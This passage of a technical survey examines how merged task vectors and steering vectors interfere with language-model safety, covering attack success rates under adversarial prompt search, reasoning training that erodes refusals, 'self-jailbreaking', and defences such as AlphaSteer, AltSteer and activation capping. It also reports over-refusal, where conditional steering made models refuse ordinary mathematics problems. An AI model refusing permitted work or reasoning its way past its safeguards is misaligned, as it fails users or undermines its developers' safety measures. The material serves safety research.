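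A benchmark that uses the training template could therefore miss the interaction. The team also ran the models' code and computed the usual four-condition interaction from the share of programs that passed their tests. On one benchmark, the size of the interaction was 4.1 points larger for code plus safety, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6. On another, the difference was −0.1. Zhu, Li and Cai describe such tests as unable to detect the interaction, but the first interval is too wide to distinguish a large effect from none.

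A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), found that the template hardly changes the interaction but does change M, the divergence from the base model, which rose about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The absolute interaction did not shrink, but the same interaction is a smaller share of a larger M. For example, an interaction of 0.002 would be 8% of 0.025 but only 0.6% of 0.32.

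This makes the missed interaction less worrying for a model that is always used with the training template than for one that also receives raw text, such as a half-written program to complete. Even with the template, though, the interaction isn't always small compared with the changes that the task vectors were meant to make. The ratio was 0.003 with two task vectors and 0.82 with six.

### Where the interaction sits in the model

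Zhu also traced the interaction through the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. At each layer, the cross-term is

I = h(both) − h(A only) − h(B only) + h(neither),

where h is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. This is the four-condition formula applied to activations instead of scores. Each layer mostly passed on the cross-term it received and created less of it anew, with shares of about 69% and 31%. The later layers also amplified what they passed on by about 8% each.

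To test what the cross-term does, Zhu subtracted it from the merged model's residual stream at one layer. The later layers rebuilt at least 99% of the cross-term by the end of the network when it was subtracted at layer 3 or 8, and 84% when it was subtracted at layer 20. Only late subtraction had much effect on the output. Subtracting the cross-term at layer 25 removed 56% of the interaction between code and safety, but made the interaction between code and mathematics slightly worse.

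Bad merges fail because of the combined activation shifts from the separate task vectors, not because of the cross-term. When Zhu merged six task vectors at a strength of 1.5, the coding score fell to 0.42 on average, from 0.91 for the code vector alone. Erasing the whole cross-term did not repair the score, even at every token position, because the sum of the six separate shifts was enough to break the model.

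Interactions between steering vectors can have different causes in activations than in scores. Two vectors could combine perfectly inside the model and still produce a bad result because the total shift is too large. An operator can fix this by reducing the vectors' strengths, but improving the angle between them won't help.

The interaction ratio can also be a poor guide to which merge is best. The table compares four methods for the same six-task merge. DARE drops most of the weight changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

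| Method | Interaction ratio | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Trimming small changes only | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| DARE | 0.67 | 0.18 |

TIES had the highest ratio and the best score. Part of the problem is that each ratio uses a different additive prediction, built from that method's own version of the task vectors. With one shared prediction, the four ratios were nearly the same. The distance between the merged model's activations and those of each single-task model was a more useful measure. It ranked the methods almost correctly in the 1.5B model and perfectly in a badly degraded 7B merge, though ranking only four methods is an easy test.

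The 6-point difference between code plus safety and code plus mathematics is real and fairly consistent, but these results make it less meaningful in practice, because a higher ratio doesn't imply a worse model.

### Predicting which merges will collapse

Using only the weights, Lee and colleagues also found that size matters. They define interference at each weight as the variance of its changes across the task vectors. If one task vector changes a weight by +3 and another by −1, the average change is 1 and the variance is 4. If both change it by +2, the variance is zero. Their warning score grows with c√(I/K), where I is this variance, K is the number of task vectors and c is the strength of the merge.

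Of 22 merges from four model families, seven fell far below the base model. A threshold on the score caught five of those seven and flagged none of the 15 harmless merges. The same threshold, left unchanged, then correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 of 14 more merges. Measures of sign conflict, the problem that TIES tries to solve, gave predictions in the wrong direction.

The variance may predict when a merge will collapse because it mostly measures how far training moved the models. For two perpendicular task vectors of equal length, the total variance is half the squared length of either vector. In one of the team's experiments, further training at a higher learning rate made each of two models better at its own subject but pushed the variance above the threshold, and their merge collapsed as predicted.

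*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why short training should be safer. After a single gradient step, a task vector is a multiple of the gradient, so adding two task vectors has the same effect as taking one step on both tasks at once. This stops being true as training continues.

Lee and colleagues' repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then shrinks every change towards zero, removing the smallest ones entirely. On the failed merge of mathematics and coding models, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 22.0% to 81.4%. The merged model still scored below the mathematics model on a set of competition problems (30.2% against 53.6%) and below the coding model on a set of coding tests (51.2% against 59.8%).

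### Merges that measure safety itself

The collapse experiments measured skill, whereas *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured safety. It merged a mathematics task vector into three chat models and tested them on 400 harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 20% to as low as 9% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 17% to as low as 7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral 7B, which was already unsafe at 48%, the rate rose above 50%. The apparent improvements came largely from how the automated judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so the mathematics vector probably had little effect on safety in Qwen and Llama.

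An automated search for adversarial prompts, run on 50 of the requests, raised Qwen's attack success rate from 24% to 48% without any merging, and to between 28% and 38% with the mathematics vector. Llama's rate barely changed in either case. Qwen was therefore vulnerable to such prompts before the merge, and adding the mathematics vector didn't make it more so. This differs from Goyal and Daumé's steering experiments, where vectors that did little damage on plain requests reduced safety under adversarial prompts. However, their vectors were meant to reduce refusals, unlike the mathematics vector.

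Ma and colleagues then asked whether geometry could have predicted these outcomes. They defined a small safety subspace from the difference in weights between each chat model and a public version with its refusal direction removed. Only about 0.1% of the squared length of the mathematics and coding vectors lay in that subspace, roughly what a few random directions out of Qwen's 3,584 would capture. The share was 99% for a task vector that removes refusals in the same way.

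However, as with steering vectors, a vector that had little overlap with the known safety direction could still weaken safety. A general instruction-following vector had an overlap of only 3.4% but raised Qwen's attack success rate from 20% to 28%. A vector from a model trained to stop refusing had an overlap of about 0.1%, the same as the mathematics vector, but raised the rate to 47%. Removing the overlapping part of that vector lowered the rate only to 45%.

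Two safety goals can also conflict. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one version of Gemma 3 1B to refuse adversarial requests and another to grade medical requests by how harmful they were. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011. After merging, the model still refused 81% to 85% of adversarial requests, but its grading accuracy fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%.

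Choudhary and colleagues blame the difference in length, since the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. When they retrained the refusal model on less data to narrow the gap, grading still failed with three of the four merging methods. A simpler possible explanation is that half of the grading vector may not be enough to teach the model to produce grades in the required form, even with no refusal vector present. Plain averaging adds each task vector at half strength, but the team tested the single-task models only at full strength. The unmerged base model graded 0.3% of requests correctly, far below chance, which suggests that it did not produce grades in the required form at all.

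Averaging weights can weaken safety even when no skill training interferes with it. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging instruction-tuned models back towards their own base models made them score worse on a toxicity test. The base models had no added skill to compete with safety, so the loss came from diluting the original safety training.

### Reasoning training that moves a model away from safety

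Fine-tuning a model for a skill can weaken its safety even before its weights are merged with another model's. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "reasoning-induced misalignment" for cases where stronger reasoning comes with more harmful behaviour. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after harmless training in mathematics or code, models could use their own reasoning to justify not refusing, for example by assuming that the user had good intentions.

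Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, looked for the cause in the activations. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. Their safety direction at each layer was the mean-difference vector between refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests. They then measured how far training had moved the model along it:

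d = (h after training − h before training) · s

where s is the safety direction, scaled to length one. A negative d means that the model moved away from refusing.

To counteract this movement, they repeated the training with an extra penalty on d², averaged over selected layers. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests fulfilled | Safety knowledge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
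| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Reasoning | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Reasoning with penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning with penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 |

Reasoning training roughly doubled the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, and the penalty reversed this. But the training hardly improved reasoning. The changes in GPQA scores were close to the noise expected from 448 questions, and results on competition mathematics were mixed. The experiment shows that training on reasoning examples made the models less safe, but it doesn't show whether better reasoning would have the same effect.

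The effect also depended on the model and the data. By the team's definition, it didn't appear in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5 14B, or when they trained the 3B model on a different mathematics dataset.

The geometric explanation fits the 7B model better than the 3B one. In the 7B model, training moved the activations away from safety in all the layers the team examined most closely, by 7.08 on average. In the 3B model, the movements differed in sign between layers and averaged almost zero, yet safety fell by about as much. The team's reasoning direction was the mean difference between correct reference solutions and the model's own wrong ones, so it also reflects differences in writing style. Its cosine with the safety direction was slightly negative in most layers and averaged about 0.13 in absolute value after a correction for general similarities between activations. By Young's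 formula, removing an overlap that small should sacrifice less than 1% of the skill gain.

The researchers also report that prompts that moved further from safety lost more safety, based on correlations with d of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. These positive correlations support the claim only if the researchers calculated the change in harmfulness as the score before training minus the score after. If they subtracted the score before training from the score after, the correlations would mean that prompts that moved towards refusal became more harmful.

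The penalty is better evidence because it acts on the movement directly. In the 3B model, penalising seven layers stopped the movement there but not in later layers, and safety didn't recover until the penalty covered 14 layers. In the 7B model, penalising five layers was enough. But the penalty also made the 7B model use extended reasoning less often, and most harmful answers came with extended reasoning, so some of the recovery may come from undoing the training. Penalising an unrelated direction with similar strength would help distinguish between the two explanations.

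### Applying these results to steering vectors

The measurements should be the easiest part to transfer to steering. Zhu, Li and Cai's interaction ratio requires only the next-token scores from four conditions, which can come from either merged weights or added vectors. Anyone testing a safety vector with a skill vector could compute it on coding prompts, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with and without a chat template. It would be best to report I and M separately as well, since the ratio can fall just because M rises.

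The danger of a large total shift should also transfer from merging to steering, because later layers receive only the shifted activations, whatever caused the shift. Steering experiments by Gurgurov and colleagues and by Deng show the same pattern.

The size of the interaction between code and safety is only an analogy for interference between steering vectors. LoRA changes many layers in ways that depend on the input, so the measured ratios include terms like BAx that constant vectors don't produce. The safety task vector is also different from a refusal direction. Sign conflict and trimming are only analogies too, because they concern individual weights. The tiny overlap between skill and safety task vectors doesn't imply a small cosine between steering vectors.

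The way the cross-term regrew after erasure may not transfer to steering either. In a merged model, every later layer has altered weights that can create the cross-term again. With steering, constant vectors cancel out of the four-condition formula, so only the nonlinear response of later layers could rebuild it.

Movement along a safety direction is easier to test, because Zhu, Zhao and colleagues already measured it in activations. One could steer a chat model with Sinii and colleagues' mathematics vectors, measure d in the later layers, and check whether refusals drop most for the requests where d is most negative. Holding d at zero would then show whether the model can keep its gain in mathematics without refusing less often.

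## Trials of methods that remove the interference

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues restored a model's safety by penalising its movement along one direction during training. Other researchers have tried to remove interference without retraining, by altering the steering vector, making the steering vanish on ordinary requests, or switching it on only under certain conditions. These methods do well on inputs similar to their calibration data, and most of their failures come from inputs that differ from it.

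### Learning which part of a vector to remove

Deleting a vector's overlap with the refusal direction, as one team tried, removed at most a quarter of its safety side effect. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to delete instead. They subtract it from the steering vector v in the same way, giving v − (v·q)q for a learned direction q of length one, and then stretch the result back to the length of v. They start with a random q and adjust it using three measurements:

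- The safety loss Lₛ measures how much less likely refusal words such as "cannot" are on harmful requests than they were without steering.
- The effect loss Lₑ measures how far the output under the cleaned vector differs from the output under the original one, over 16 tokens, on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour.
- The false-refusal loss L_f measures how much likelier refusal words have become on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

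The aim is to minimise Lₛ while keeping Lₑ below a small tolerance ε and L_f at or below zero. In practice, they adjust q to lower

Lₛ + λₑ(Lₑ − ε) + λ_f L_f.

Each multiplier λ grows while its limit is exceeded and shrinks otherwise, so nobody has to balance the three losses by hand. Cleaning one vector for a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model takes about 90 minutes on one graphics card.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three vectors and seven sets of harmful requests, six of them adversarial.

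| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The cleaned vectors mostly preserved the intended change in behaviour, which averaged 104.9% of the original in Qwen 7B, 112.6% in Llama and 87.6% in Qwen 14B. False refusals on borderline requests stayed within 3.2 points of the unsteered rate. However, at a multiplier of 1.5, Llama's cleaned corrigibility vector still raised the attack success rate by 12.5 points on one set of requests, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

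### Whether the harmful part is separate

One of Li and Kasneci's experiments makes it hard to fully accept their conclusion that a steering vector contains a separable component that damages safety and contributes little to the intended effect. In it, they cleaned Llama's corrigibility vector again without one or both of the limits. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, in points.

| Version | Attack success rate | Corrigibility score (0–10) | False refusal rate |
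|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.7 | −1.8 |
| Cleaned, both limits | +1.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.5 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.3 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.2 | +50.4 |

Without either limit, false refusals rose by 50 points. Removing a harmful part, even too much of it, should leave a weaker vector rather than produce a strong refusal vector.

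Subtracting a vector v's component along one direction and then restoring its length can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90° away. For example, if v = (1, 0) and the direction is q = (0.8, −0.6), then v·q = 0.8. The subtraction gives (1, 0) − (0.64, −0.48) = (0.36, 0.48), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) at full length. The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 0.8. If it represents refusal, the procedure has added a large push towards refusal.

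The cleaned vector is therefore the original plus a learned safety vector, −(v·q)q, rescaled. This would also explain why Qwen became safer than it was without steering. The two limits stop the vector from turning too far. The experiments show that a safer vector with much the same effect often exists near the original. This is useful to an operator, and it amounts to successfully combining a behaviour vector with a safety vector, but it doesn't mean that the original consisted of two separate parts. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as entangled with the steering effect and with appropriate refusals.

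They also compared removing one, two, four and eight directions, and found that one gave the best trade-off. This comparison can't show how many directions the damage occupies, because removing eight directions from a single vector only subtracts its projection onto the space they span. That projection is itself one vector, so removing a suitable single direction would have exactly the same effect. The results must have differed because the optimisation reached different solutions.

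### Cleaning a skill vector

The main tests involve steering dispositions such as power-seeking, rather than task skills. The closest to a skill is a test on Qwen 7B of a vector for short answers. The original vector raised the average attack success rate by 8.0 points, while the cleaned vector lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened answers just as much.

Cleaning the vectors did not reduce the damage they did to mathematical accuracy. Llama scored 81.9% on GSM8K without steering. At a multiplier of 1, the original vectors lowered this score by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the cleaned ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. None of the three losses measures mathematics, so there was no reason to expect cleaning to reduce this side effect. One could add a fourth limit for mathematics.

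Cleaning the mathematics vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained would be harder because they are applied at every layer, and each would need its own q. The effect loss also covers only 16 tokens, a small part of a written solution. A better version might test whether the final answers are still correct.

An operator also cannot learn q once and reuse it for other vectors. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for their three main behaviours and removed that average from a sycophancy vector. This reduced the vector's effect on the attack success rate from +10.6 to +4.7 points, while removing a direction learned specifically for that vector brought the effect to −5.5 points.

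### Leaving ordinary requests unmoved

A refusal vector that acts on every prompt will also act on mathematics problems. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, therefore compute the added vector from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

where Δ is a matrix and λ sets the strength. They want Δh to be zero on harmless prompts and equal to the refusal direction r on harmful ones.

To get the zeros, they record the activation at the last token of many harmless prompts and make these the columns of a matrix H. The null space of H, in their usage, is the set of directions perpendicular to every column. If P is the matrix that projects onto this space, then PH = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = MP therefore gives

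ΔH = MPH = 0,

whatever M is. To find P, they use the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero. These are the right directions because xᵀHHᵀx is the squared length of Hᵀx, which is zero only if x is perpendicular to every column.

They then choose M so that MP maps harmful activations as close to r as possible, with a penalty on large entries. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the whole procedure takes about 90 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B.

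For a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmless activations are (2, 0), (3, 0) and (−1, 0), and a typical harmful one is (2, 1). The null space is the vertical axis, so P keeps only the second coordinate, h₂. If we ignore the penalty, the solution is Δh = h₂r. The harmful prompt receives the full refusal vector and the harmless prompts receive nothing, even though all have large first coordinates.

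The same pattern holds in 4,096 dimensions. Every harmful activation has the same target r, so the solution always has the form Δh = (w·h)r for some fixed vector w. AlphaSteer therefore adds an ordinary refusal vector, scaled by a linear score of the activation. The null-space constraint makes that score zero on the harmless sample.

Sheng and colleagues tested this on adversarial harmful requests and on 100 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the results as percentages and includes conditional steering for later comparison. Each figure in the safety column is the average of seven results. The paper's printed averages for Llama don't quite match the results they summarise, so the table uses recomputed ones.

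| Model | Steering | Harmful requests refused | GSM8K | MATH | Borderline harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 49 | 81 | 45 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Constant refusal vector | 100 | 65 | 37 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conditional steering | 83 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 93 | 84 | 46 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 21 | 96 | 67 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Constant refusal vector | 100 | 1 | 2 | 72 |
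| Qwen2.5 7B | Conditional steering | 67 | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97 | 95 | 65 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25 | 79 | 44 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Constant refusal vector | 99 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Conditional steering | 73 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98 | 79 | 43 | 79 |

With 100 problems per benchmark, differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the difference between AlphaSteer and the constant vector is much larger. AlphaSteer keeps nearly all of the safety that the constant vector provides and nearly all of the model's mathematical ability.

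### Inputs unlike the harmless sample

According to *PatchBench* (2026), the steering is guaranteed to vanish only for harmless prompts whose activations are weighted sums of activations in the estimation data. In the two-dimensional example, an unfamiliar harmless prompt at (2, 0.5) would receive half the refusal vector, and one at (2, −0.5) would be pushed away from refusal.

The zeros are approximate even on the sample, because in general no direction is perpendicular to all of the roughly 14,000 harmless prompts that Sheng and colleagues used. They therefore treated the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. In Llama, changing that share improves either skill or safety and worsens the other.

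| Share of eigenvalues treated as zero | Harmful requests refused | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 81 | 45 |
| 60% | 93 | 84 | 46 |
| 90% | 98 | 78 | 42 |
| 99% | 99 | 33 | 23 |

The harmless sample included 900 mathematics problems, which could have made the mathematics tests too easy. When the team left them out, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% in Llama and fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen and from 79% to 78% in Gemma. The ordinary instructions in the sample already covered most of the directions found in mathematics activations. On average, 92% of the squared length of a mathematics activation lay in the span of the sample's main directions when the mathematics problems were left out, compared with 97% when they were included.

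Shrinking the sample did much more damage. With 3,000 harmless prompts, Llama answered only 58% of borderline harmless requests, and its GSM8K score fell to 78%. With 1,000 prompts, those figures fell to 48% and 46%. Because 1,000 is fewer than the number of dimensions, the constraint can hold exactly for every prompt in the sample, yet the model still lost almost half of its GSM8K score. Covering what users will ask matters much more than satisfying the constraint on the sample.

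A skill vector can also move activations outside that coverage. Adding αb to the activation before AlphaSteer acts changes AlphaSteer's score by α(w·b), which adds an extra λα(w·b)r to the activation on every prompt. In the example, b = (1, 0.5) with α = 1 would add half a refusal vector on every mathematics problem. Neither intervention has this effect alone, so it is an interaction, and it arises before any nonlinear layer is involved. An operator could avoid it by collecting the harmless activations with the skill vector switched on, or by choosing a skill vector for which w·b is zero.

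The same algebra can be used during training. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train a model for safety with reinforcement learning and project each safety update into the null space of general-task inputs. If the columns of K are the inputs a weight matrix W receives on general tasks, an update Δ with ΔK = 0 gives (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's outputs on those inputs don't change. They report better safety than existing methods with no loss in mathematics, code or instruction following, using 40% of a public safety dataset. They also prove that the method preserves the model's core abilities, but ΔK = 0 keeps outputs unchanged only for inputs in the span of K, so the choice of general tasks matters as much as the choice of harmless sample does in AlphaSteer.

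### Steering only when a condition is met

Conditional steering applies a steering vector only to prompts that meet a condition. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) pairs the steering vector v with a condition vector c. The method compares the activation with c and adds v only if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. Otherwise the model runs unchanged, so a perfect condition would leave responses to harmless prompts unaffected.

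In the table above, it eliminated all mathematical ability in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Sheng and colleagues examined the similarity scores in Llama and found that most mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the same collapse, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 74.6% to 0.4% in Llama and from 82.9% to 1.1% in Qwen.

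Both teams were promoting rival methods and had little incentive to tune this one well. The original paper warns that results are highly sensitive to the threshold and other settings. Adding mathematics problems to the harmless examples that set the threshold might fix this error, though AlphaSteer didn't need them. Small errors also matter more with a threshold, because a prompt just past it receives the whole refusal vector, whereas AlphaSteer would steer it only slightly.

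The usual test for false refusals would not have revealed the problem. It uses borderline harmless requests, which sound dangerous but resemble everyday questions. Llama answered 90% of them with conditional steering and 92% without steering. The prompts that the condition misjudged, by contrast, contained nothing that sounds dangerous.

Continuously adjusting the steering strength doesn't reliably prevent the interference either. Kwon and colleagues also tested AdaSteer, which sets the strength according to the model's internal signs of harmfulness and refusal. It lowered Llama's GSM8K score by only 2.8 points but lowered Qwen's from 82.9% to 7.4%.

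### AltSteer's gate and its two vectors

Kwon and colleagues propose AltSteer, which instead averages the cosine between the prompt's last activation and the refusal direction over all layers and steers only if the average is positive. Mathematics problems rarely meet this condition. GSM8K accuracy was 74.3% in Llama and 83.2% in Qwen, within half a point of the unsteered scores, and results on competition problems were just as close.

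Of the prompts that met the condition for steering, 96% were harmful in Llama and 99% in Qwen, but 23% of harmful prompts in Llama and 19% in Qwen did not meet it. The condition depends on whether the model is already inclined to refuse, so a harmful request that the model fails to refuse on its own may well fail to trigger steering too. Kwon and colleagues' main tests used plain harmful requests, so they may not show how often this happens.

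AltSteer is meant to make refusals more useful, and it hardly changes how often the model refuses. Llama refused about 85% of harmful requests without steering and 84% with it. Once triggered, AltSteer starts with a strong refusal vector, then weakens it as the answer proceeds and strengthens an "alternative" vector. The alternative vector is the difference between refusals that give a reason and suggest something safe and refusals that don't. Kwon and colleagues make it perpendicular to the refusal vector at each layer.

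They tested each vector alone in Llama, so the results cover all four conditions, which is rare. The last column is the product of the first two and gives the share of all responses that contained an unsafe alternative.

| Condition | Responses with an alternative (%) | Share of those that were unsafe (%) | All responses with an unsafe alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vector | 24.5 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
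| Refusal vector only | 24.4 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Alternative vector only | 66.6 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| Both vectors | 74.6 | 18.0 | 13.4 |

If the two vectors' effects on the first column simply added up, using both would give 66.5%. The actual figure is 74.6%, an interaction of about +8 points. With 1,345 requests, the standard error is at most about 2.4 points, so the interaction is unlikely to be chance. The vectors interacted even though they are perpendicular, and in this case the interaction helped. However, the alternative vector governs the style of a refusal, and a vector for a task skill might behave differently.

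Responses with a safe alternative rose from 22% to 61%, but those with an unsafe one, shown in the last column, also rose, from 2% to 13%. The refusal vector reduced this harm but did not eliminate it. In Qwen, which already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, AltSteer slightly lowered the share of safe ones, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

### Activation capping

Capping combines a condition with a variable strength. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. With v as this direction, scaled to length one, capping replaces the activation with

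h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v.

If the threshold τ is 5 and the activation's component along v is 7, capping changes nothing. If the component is 3, capping adds 2v to bring it up to 5. Unlike conditional steering, capping doesn't cause a jump at the threshold, because a small shortfall gets a small correction.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the components they had recorded in a large set of responses, some from the default assistant and some in character. They applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The cap reduced harmful responses to 1,100 adversarial prompts aimed at the model's persona by nearly 60%. These prompts had succeeded at least 65% of the time without the cap, so at least a quarter must still have worked with it.

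The same settings caused no overall loss on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, math (GSM8K) and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. This is encouraging because the cap applied at every token and the GSM8K test had 1,000 problems, whereas Raj's constant vectors lowered GSM8K scores by about 10 points. However, the models were much larger than Raj's. The researchers also chose the settings using the same benchmarks and the same kind of adversarial prompts, so results on new tests would probably be somewhat worse.

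Math performance may hold up because math questions rarely trigger a large correction. The researchers found that models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing conversations, technical questions and well-defined tasks. Models drifted away in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI. The cap therefore acts most in conversations that ordinary skill benchmarks don't cover. Of the four tests, only the emotional-intelligence test, with 171 problems, comes close to covering them.

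The threshold also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen3 32B's default state in 31 languages. That state lay above the English threshold only in English, so an English cap would alter the average ordinary response in the other 30 languages. The change would tend to be largest in languages with the least text on the web. The axis also differs between languages, with a cosine to the English axis of 0.91 in Spanish and 0.38 in Swahili. Yoo and colleagues didn't test skills under the cap, so we don't know how much it would harm them in other languages, but English benchmarks can't rule out such harm.

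### What each method needs to know in advance

None of these methods requires detailed knowledge of every skill, but each requires a good sample of some kind. The last column of the table is inferred from how the methods work, because their tests didn't combine them with a separate task-skill vector.

| Method | Needed in advance | When a new skill vector requires recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained ablation | The vector to clean, prompts that show its effect, and harmful and harmless requests | Always, because the learned direction is specific to the vector |
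| AlphaSteer | A refusal direction, harmful requests and a broad sample of harmless ones | If the vector changes the linear score |
| Conditional steering | A steering vector, a condition vector and a threshold | If the vector moves prompts across the threshold |
| AltSteer | A refusal direction, and explained and unexplained refusals | If the vector changes the average alignment with refusal |
| Activation capping | The assistant axis and its typical range, probably for each language | If the vector moves ordinary answers below the threshold |

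When a skill vector is present, capping has an advantage over a refusal gate. At the layer where it acts, capping can cancel only the part of the skill vector that lies along the assistant axis, while a gate that triggers by mistake can block the whole answer. Constrained ablation leaves a single fixed vector to add, so there is no condition that could trigger by mistake while the model runs.

An operator who adds a skill vector usually knows which tasks it is for, which makes the sampling problem easier. For a mathematics vector, the operator could run a few thousand mathematics problems with the vector switched on and include those activations when fitting AlphaSteer or setting a threshold. The operator would also have to run general requests with the vector on, because it will shift their activations too.
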